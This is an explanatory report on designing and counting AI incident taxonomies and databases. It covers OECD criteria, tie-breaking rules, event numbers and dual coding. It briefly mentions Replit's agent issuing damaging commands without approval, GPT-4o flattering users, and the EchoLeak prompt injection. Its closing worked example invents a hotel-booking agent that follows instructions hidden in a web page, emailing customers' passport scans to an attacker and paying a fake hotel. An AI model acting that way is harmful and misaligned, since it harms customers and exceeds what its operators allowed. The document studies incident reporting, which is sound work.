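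A new legal category could provide another test. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the SEC define which AI incidents are important enough for companies to disclose, such as systematic model failures and major service outages. The proposal is based on the SEC's 2023 rule for cybersecurity incidents. If the SEC adopted such a definition, researchers could repeat the study by Chincholikar and Chawla, which found 4 disclosures in 307 incidents. In a second sample of the same size, they would need about 13 disclosures to show a statistically significant increase. An increase would show that a legal definition can change what investors learn, but researchers would still have to check whether investors or companies then spent differently.

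## Can the overlaps be removed without losing information?

Sidhu and colleagues ask whether incident categories can be mutually exclusive and cover every case without becoming too coarse to be informative. In principle they can, but only if there are enough categories. In the invented set of 100 incidents, 40 fit both A and B. Making "A and B" a separate category would remove the overlap and keep all the information. Three overlapping categories can combine in seven ways, which is manageable. OWASP's ten categories for agents can combine in 1,023 ways (2¹⁰ − 1), more than twice the number of records in the Agent Incident Registry assigned any of them.

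People usually limit the number of categories by merging some or adding one called "other", and both discard detail. Kumar and colleagues sorted the 487 records in their registry into eight families by how the failure began, and 113 (23%) ended up in "other", a label that doesn't show how the failure began. It is usually more practical to keep the overlapping labels and stop them from distorting the totals.

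### One taxonomy or several?

With a single taxonomy, regulators in different countries could compare their records without relabelling them. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) argues that governments should agree on a format before they set up reporting systems, because aligning the systems afterwards would be costly and inefficient. Researchers looking for patterns across thousands of incidents also need common categories. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) proposes a standard for one sector.

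The case for several taxonomies is that people use incident records for different purposes. A hospital choosing a diagnostic tool wants to know how patients were hurt, while the tool's engineers want to know what broke. Separate taxonomies are also easier to keep current. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a taxonomy of AI technologies from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". A database with separate taxonomies for technology and harm could replace the technology taxonomy without changing the harm one.

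The AI Incident Database (AIID) hosts several taxonomies but limits which ones it accepts. Under its *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025), a new taxonomy should not substantially duplicate an existing one. Its definitions should be clear enough to settle disputes, each category should have a unique identifier, and ideally the categories should map to those of other major taxonomies. The rule against duplication keeps out a second list of harms with slightly different names, but it doesn't remove overlaps within a taxonomy. Peer review is preferred, but the policy doesn't require anyone to measure whether two people choose the same labels.

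Hosting several taxonomies makes it harder to keep track of their versions. According to the AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies*, each taxonomy is the responsibility of the organisation that contributed it. The list describes MIT's taxonomy as having 23 specific domains, while Sidhu and colleagues count 24, probably because MIT added one.

Hoffmann and Frase's harm framework offers a compromise by giving users a common core that they adapt to their own data and questions. The AIID version documents its definitions and changes in one place, so readers can compare it with other versions. A hospital and a police force could share a definition of actual harm and still add their own types of harm.

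The two sides are compatible if a standard covers the basic facts of an event and leaves the classification open. People can agree on a date or a system's name much more easily than on whether a leak is mainly a security failure or a privacy violation.

### The OECD's 29 criteria

The OECD's common framework comes close to removing the overlaps without losing information. Perset and colleagues collected 88 criteria from four sources, including the AIID and a database of product recalls, and kept 29. Ten of these appear in at least three of the sources, and the other 19 fill gaps.

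Seven criteria are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's connection to the incident, details of the person reporting, supporting material, severity and type of harm. People can select several types of harm, so they can record that a victim lost both money and privacy.

The framework is weaker at preventing duplicate reports. The date, country and system name are all optional, so two people could file complete reports on the same event without giving officials an easy way to match them. None of the 29 criteria is an event number, although the OECD's monitor gives its own entries ID numbers.

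Some criteria also overlap. Harm to fundamental rights and harm to critical infrastructure are both listed as types of harm, but each also has a separate checkbox, so adding up the two fields would count some incidents twice. The severity field also accepts more than one answer, so someone could mark the same event as both a "hazard" and a "serious incident". A country that adopts the framework could fix most of this, because Perset and colleagues allow it to make more criteria mandatory and adjust the form.

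### Tie-breaking rules and primary labels

People can use a written tie-breaking rule to choose a label when two fit. Kumar and colleagues label an agent's autonomy by the most independent action it took in the event, regardless of how its maker advertises it. In their worked examples, Replit's agent was "semi-autonomous" because it issued several damaging commands without approval for each one, but within a task that a user had given it. Copilot was only an "assistant" in EchoLeak because it fetched the malicious email while answering a user's question.

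Even a simple field can need such a rule. The European Commission's reporting template has a field for when an incident ended. Sidhu and colleagues note that this could mean the day engineers fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. Their own template defines the end date as the day the system returned to normal.

Tie-breaking rules make labels more consistent and ensure that totals add up to the number of incidents. But they hide lower-ranked categories, as the FBI's hierarchy rule did with robberies. Strict rules can also produce absurd labels in unusual cases, so Atherton and McGregor treat the AIID's rules as defaults. Editors may depart from them if following them would make a record less accurate, and should briefly note any departure that affects where one incident ends and another begins. This flexibility makes labels somewhat less consistent.

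Recording secondary labels alongside the primary one keeps the information that a tie-breaking rule would discard. Analysts can then publish two totals for each category, one for incidents where it is the primary label and one for incidents where it appears at all. The difference between them shows how much the category's primary total depends on the tie-breaking rule.

The primary label still needs a good rule of its own. In Kumar and colleagues' registry, the first label listed is the primary one. When a written rule adds a label, that label goes after any a curator has already chosen, unless someone overrides the order. The primary label can therefore depend on which label was added first.

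### Separate fields for cause, method and harm

Many overlaps arise because one list mixes causes, attack methods and harms. If each has its own field with five options, 15 labels can describe 125 combinations, and reporters don't have to choose between "prompt injection" and "data leak" for an incident that involves both.

Kumar and colleagues separate the way an event became public from whether it did any harm:

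| How the event became public | Records | With actual harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 | 84% |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 | 95% |
| Responsible disclosure of a flaw | 199 | 2 | 1% |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 3% |
| All records | 487 | 184 | 38% |

The table shows that the 38% figure mostly depends on how many findings from researchers the registry includes. Without the first field, a reader might mistake it for the chance that an agent's failure hurts someone.

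Separate fields can also point to different fixes. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, give the example of a prompt injection that makes an agent send private data to a stranger. One cause is in the system, which didn't check its input well enough, and another is in its surroundings, a web page containing malicious text. The developer can improve the checks, and whoever runs the agent can block the page.

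Ezell and colleagues admit that a system and its surroundings can be hard to tell apart, and they recommend choosing the category that best helps to find a fix. This works well for investigating incidents but poorly for counting them, because a developer and a customer may be able to make different fixes and so choose different labels for the same incident.

Adding fields also leaves more blanks. In 390 of the registry's 487 records, the sources don't show whether a safeguard worked, and the field for an agent's access to tools is "unknown" in every record. Causes are especially hard to identify from outside, because public databases usually lack an agent's logs and written reasoning. Even developers can have trouble identifying them. After an April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter its users, OpenAI could only suggest that several changes, each seemingly beneficial, might have combined to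 cause it.

### Overlaps in a machine-readable vocabulary

Golpayegani and colleagues built two vocabularies that let software store and search information about AI risks under the EU AI Act. AIRO, the AI Risk Ontology, has 56 general classes, such as "risk source", "consequence" and "impact". VAIR, the Vocabulary of AI Risks, has 402 narrower classes, including 118 purposes for using AI.

One taxonomy deliberately allows some classes to overlap. One of its test cases is VioGén, a system that Spanish police use to estimate whether an abuser will attack the same victim again. VioGén probably fits two of the EU AI Act's high-risk categories, one for predicting who will become a victim of crime and one for deciding who qualifies for essential public assistance. Forcing it into one category would hide a legal reason for regulating it. A machine-readable record can list VioGén in both categories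 as one system, so a program can find it under either and count it once.

Golpayegani and colleagues say it was not practical to create an exhaustive taxonomy that everyone agreed on. Describing incidents in formal statements takes work, because somebody has to translate each written account. If that person chooses the wrong class, a program can't detect the error as long as the result is logically consistent.

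### Marks for doubt and for missing labels

A confidence mark separates firm labels from guesses. The MIT AI Risk Repository's incident tracker shows a confidence level for each incident's classification. Sidhu and colleagues want people who report an incident to mark dates, numbers of victims and economic losses as known, estimated or unknown.

Marking disputed labels lets analysts test whether a result depends on them. In the registry, 124 of the 380 records in which an agent acted (33%) involved actual harm. The share is 32% without the records whose causal role Kumar and colleagues marked as debatable. Assigning all the disputed records to make the share as low as possible gives 27%, and assigning them to make it as high as possible gives 42%. Readers can therefore trust the rough size of the figure, but not a difference of a few percentage points.

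The registry also marks 36 records as "out of scope" for OWASP's agent categories instead of leaving the field blank. A blank could mean that no category fits or that nobody has looked yet. With the explicit mark, analysts know to divide by 451 records rather than 487 when calculating a category's share.

Marking labels as uncertain takes little effort, but people can do it inconsistently. A cautious editor might mark half of all labels as uncertain, while a confident one might mark almost none. A confidence percentage is useful only if somebody has checked that labels given 90% confidence are correct about 90% of the time.

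### Permanent event numbers

Labels often change as people learn more, so the number that identifies an event should not depend on them. Kumar and colleagues give each record a permanent number and never reuse it. If they merge two records, the retired number becomes an alias for the surviving one. They also publish every merge decision, so someone who disagrees can recalculate the total. The AIID similarly redirects retired incident numbers to the records that replaced them.

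Sidhu and colleagues propose that the authority assign a number to the first official report of an incident and that the company quote it in every follow-up. This would prevent a common kind of double-counting, but only among reports to the same authority. EchoLeak is CVE-2025-32711 in one collection and AIR-2025-0039 in another, and a program can't match the two numbers unless someone records the link.

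Event numbers don't solve the problem of campaigns either, because the AIID can record a campaign and one of its parts as separate incidents. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to link the two as "related incidents", but editors use the same link for separate events that share a culprit or a lawsuit. A program therefore can't use the links to determine which incidents to leave out of a total. A separate "part of" field would fix this, but editors would have to make another judgement.

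### Publishing how often labels occur together

If a database publishes the number of incidents that two categories share, readers can add the categories and subtract the overlap to count each incident once. They can also use the overlap to check a published total. Golpayegani and colleagues report 121 studies that cite their work, of which 63 cite AIRO, 58 cite VAIR and 10 cite both. Because the paper gives the overlap, readers can see that the total appears to count ten studies twice (63 + 58 = 121) and that the correct figure would be 111.

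Such tables can also prevent wrong conclusions about causes. Among the registry's records in which a generative AI system acted, 8% of those involving assistants and 54% of those involving fully autonomous agents had actual harm. This looks like strong evidence that autonomy is dangerous. But Kumar and colleagues also publish the figures by how each event became public:

| | Assistants | Fully autonomous agents |
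|---|---|---|
| Attacks in the wild and failures without an attacker | 6 of 7 harmful (86%) | 30 of 33 harmful (91%) |
| Disclosures and demonstrations | 1 of 76 harmful (1%) | 2 of 26 harmful (8%) |
| All | 7 of 83 harmful (8%) | 32 of 59 harmful (54%) |

Within each row, the gap is much smaller. Most of the difference in the last row arises because the records about assistants come mainly from researchers, whose work rarely hurts anyone. Autonomy may still be dangerous, but we can't tell from these records.

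Overlap tables grow quickly. Ten categories have 45 pairs, and calculating the combined total of three categories also requires the number of incidents that all three share. Publishing the individual records avoids this problem, but governments often can't do that with confidential reports.

### Labelling old records under both schemes

When a database changes its categories, its editors can label a sample of old records under both the old scheme and the new one. This practice, called dual coding, shows how much of a change in the totals comes from the new categories.

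Suppose 50 of 200 sampled records had the label "prompt injection" under the old definitions. Under the new ones, 35 keep it, 15 lose it and 5 others gain it, leaving 40. The ratio of new to old is 40 ÷ 50 = 0.8. Suppose also that the database had 300 prompt injections last year under the old scheme and has 260 this year under the new one. Last year's figure would have been about 300 × 0.8 = 240 under the new scheme, so prompt injections rose by about 8%, although the unadjusted counts fell by 13%.

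With a sample of this size, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.65 to 0.95. That would put last year's figure between 195 and 285, so even the direction of the change is uncertain. Halving the range would require about 800 records instead of 200, which at 15 minutes each would raise the labelling time from 50 hours to 200. Some old records may also lack the facts needed to apply the new definitions.

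In their guide for the AIID, Atherton and McGregor expect new incidents to have labels for the systems involved when the evidence supports them, but editors who update an old incident for another reason don't have to research missing labels. A rise in incidents involving "AI agent systems" could therefore partly reflect more complete labels on newer records. The guide also recommends that large clean-ups have a defined scope and a recoverable record of changes, which would make dual coding possible later if the old labels survive.

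Good design can also reduce the need for relabelling. Golpayegani and colleagues examined seven legislative versions of the EU's AI Act and found that the general concepts stayed largely the same while the specific ones kept changing, so they put the general concepts in AIRO and the specific ones in VAIR. They also kept some purposes that legislators had removed from the Act's high-risk list, so that records using them would still have a valid label. This makes the vocabulary more stable but leaves it with terms that no longer match the law.

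### Do the remedies improve agreement?

There is little direct evidence that these designs make people label incidents more consistently. A second reviewer checked every record in the Agent Incident Registry but could see the existing labels, so Kumar and colleagues don't report a measure of agreement. An independent check would be especially useful because their employer sells security products for AI agents. Perset and colleagues encourage national authorities to test the OECD framework but report no test results of their own.

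Golpayegani and colleagues tested their vocabularies by using them to describe one invented system and two real ones, and by running automatic checks for logical errors. These tests show that the vocabularies can describe such cases, but not that two people would describe the same case in the same way.

The AIID's editors have spent years developing their guidelines in response to new technologies, new kinds of harm and frequent discussion, according to Paeth and colleagues. That experience is a good reason to take the guidelines seriously, but it doesn't show how much they improve agreement. Researchers could test this directly by giving the same 200 incidents to two groups, only one of which has the guidelines, and comparing agreement within each group. They should also check how much detail each group records, since recording less detail can raise agreement.

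### One record for an invented failure

Suppose a travel agency uses a commercial AI agent to book hotels. On March 3 the agent reads a web page in which an attacker has hidden instructions. It emails the passport scans of about 300 customers to the attacker and pays €40,000 to a fake hotel. The agency sends a regulator an initial report and a follow-up, two newspapers cover the story, and a security company publishes an analysis.

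| Field | Entry | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Event number | 2026-0412 | One incident |
| Part of a larger event | None known | If there is one, count either the whole or its parts |
| Documents | Two official reports, two news stories, one analysis | Five documents about one incident |
| Date harm began | March 3 (known) | Determines the month and year of the incident |
| Vulnerability | One CVE number | One flaw, however many agencies use the agent |
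| Cause | The agent could send files and money without approval (known) | Once among causes |
| Attack method | Prompt injection through a web page (known) | Once among attack methods |
| Outcome | Actual harm | Once among harmful incidents |
| Type of harm | Primary: privacy. Secondary: financial | Once under each type, but once in the overall total |
| People affected | 300 (estimated) | In a separate total for people |
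| OWASP agent category | Primary: goal hijack. Secondary: tool misuse | Once under each category, but once in the overall total |

The record has six labels for cause, method, harm and OWASP category. If a database stored each of the five documents as a separate incident with all six labels, this one failure would appear as five incidents with 30 labels. Because the documents share an event number, they count as one incident. An analyst can still find it by searching for prompt injection, privacy or financial loss, and can see that all three searches return the same event.

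If the same web page tricks another travel agency the next day, the editors still have to decide whether that is a new incident. They could give it its own number and link both incidents to a campaign, or add the second agency to the existing record. The form allows either, so the database needs a written rule to keep its editors consistent.
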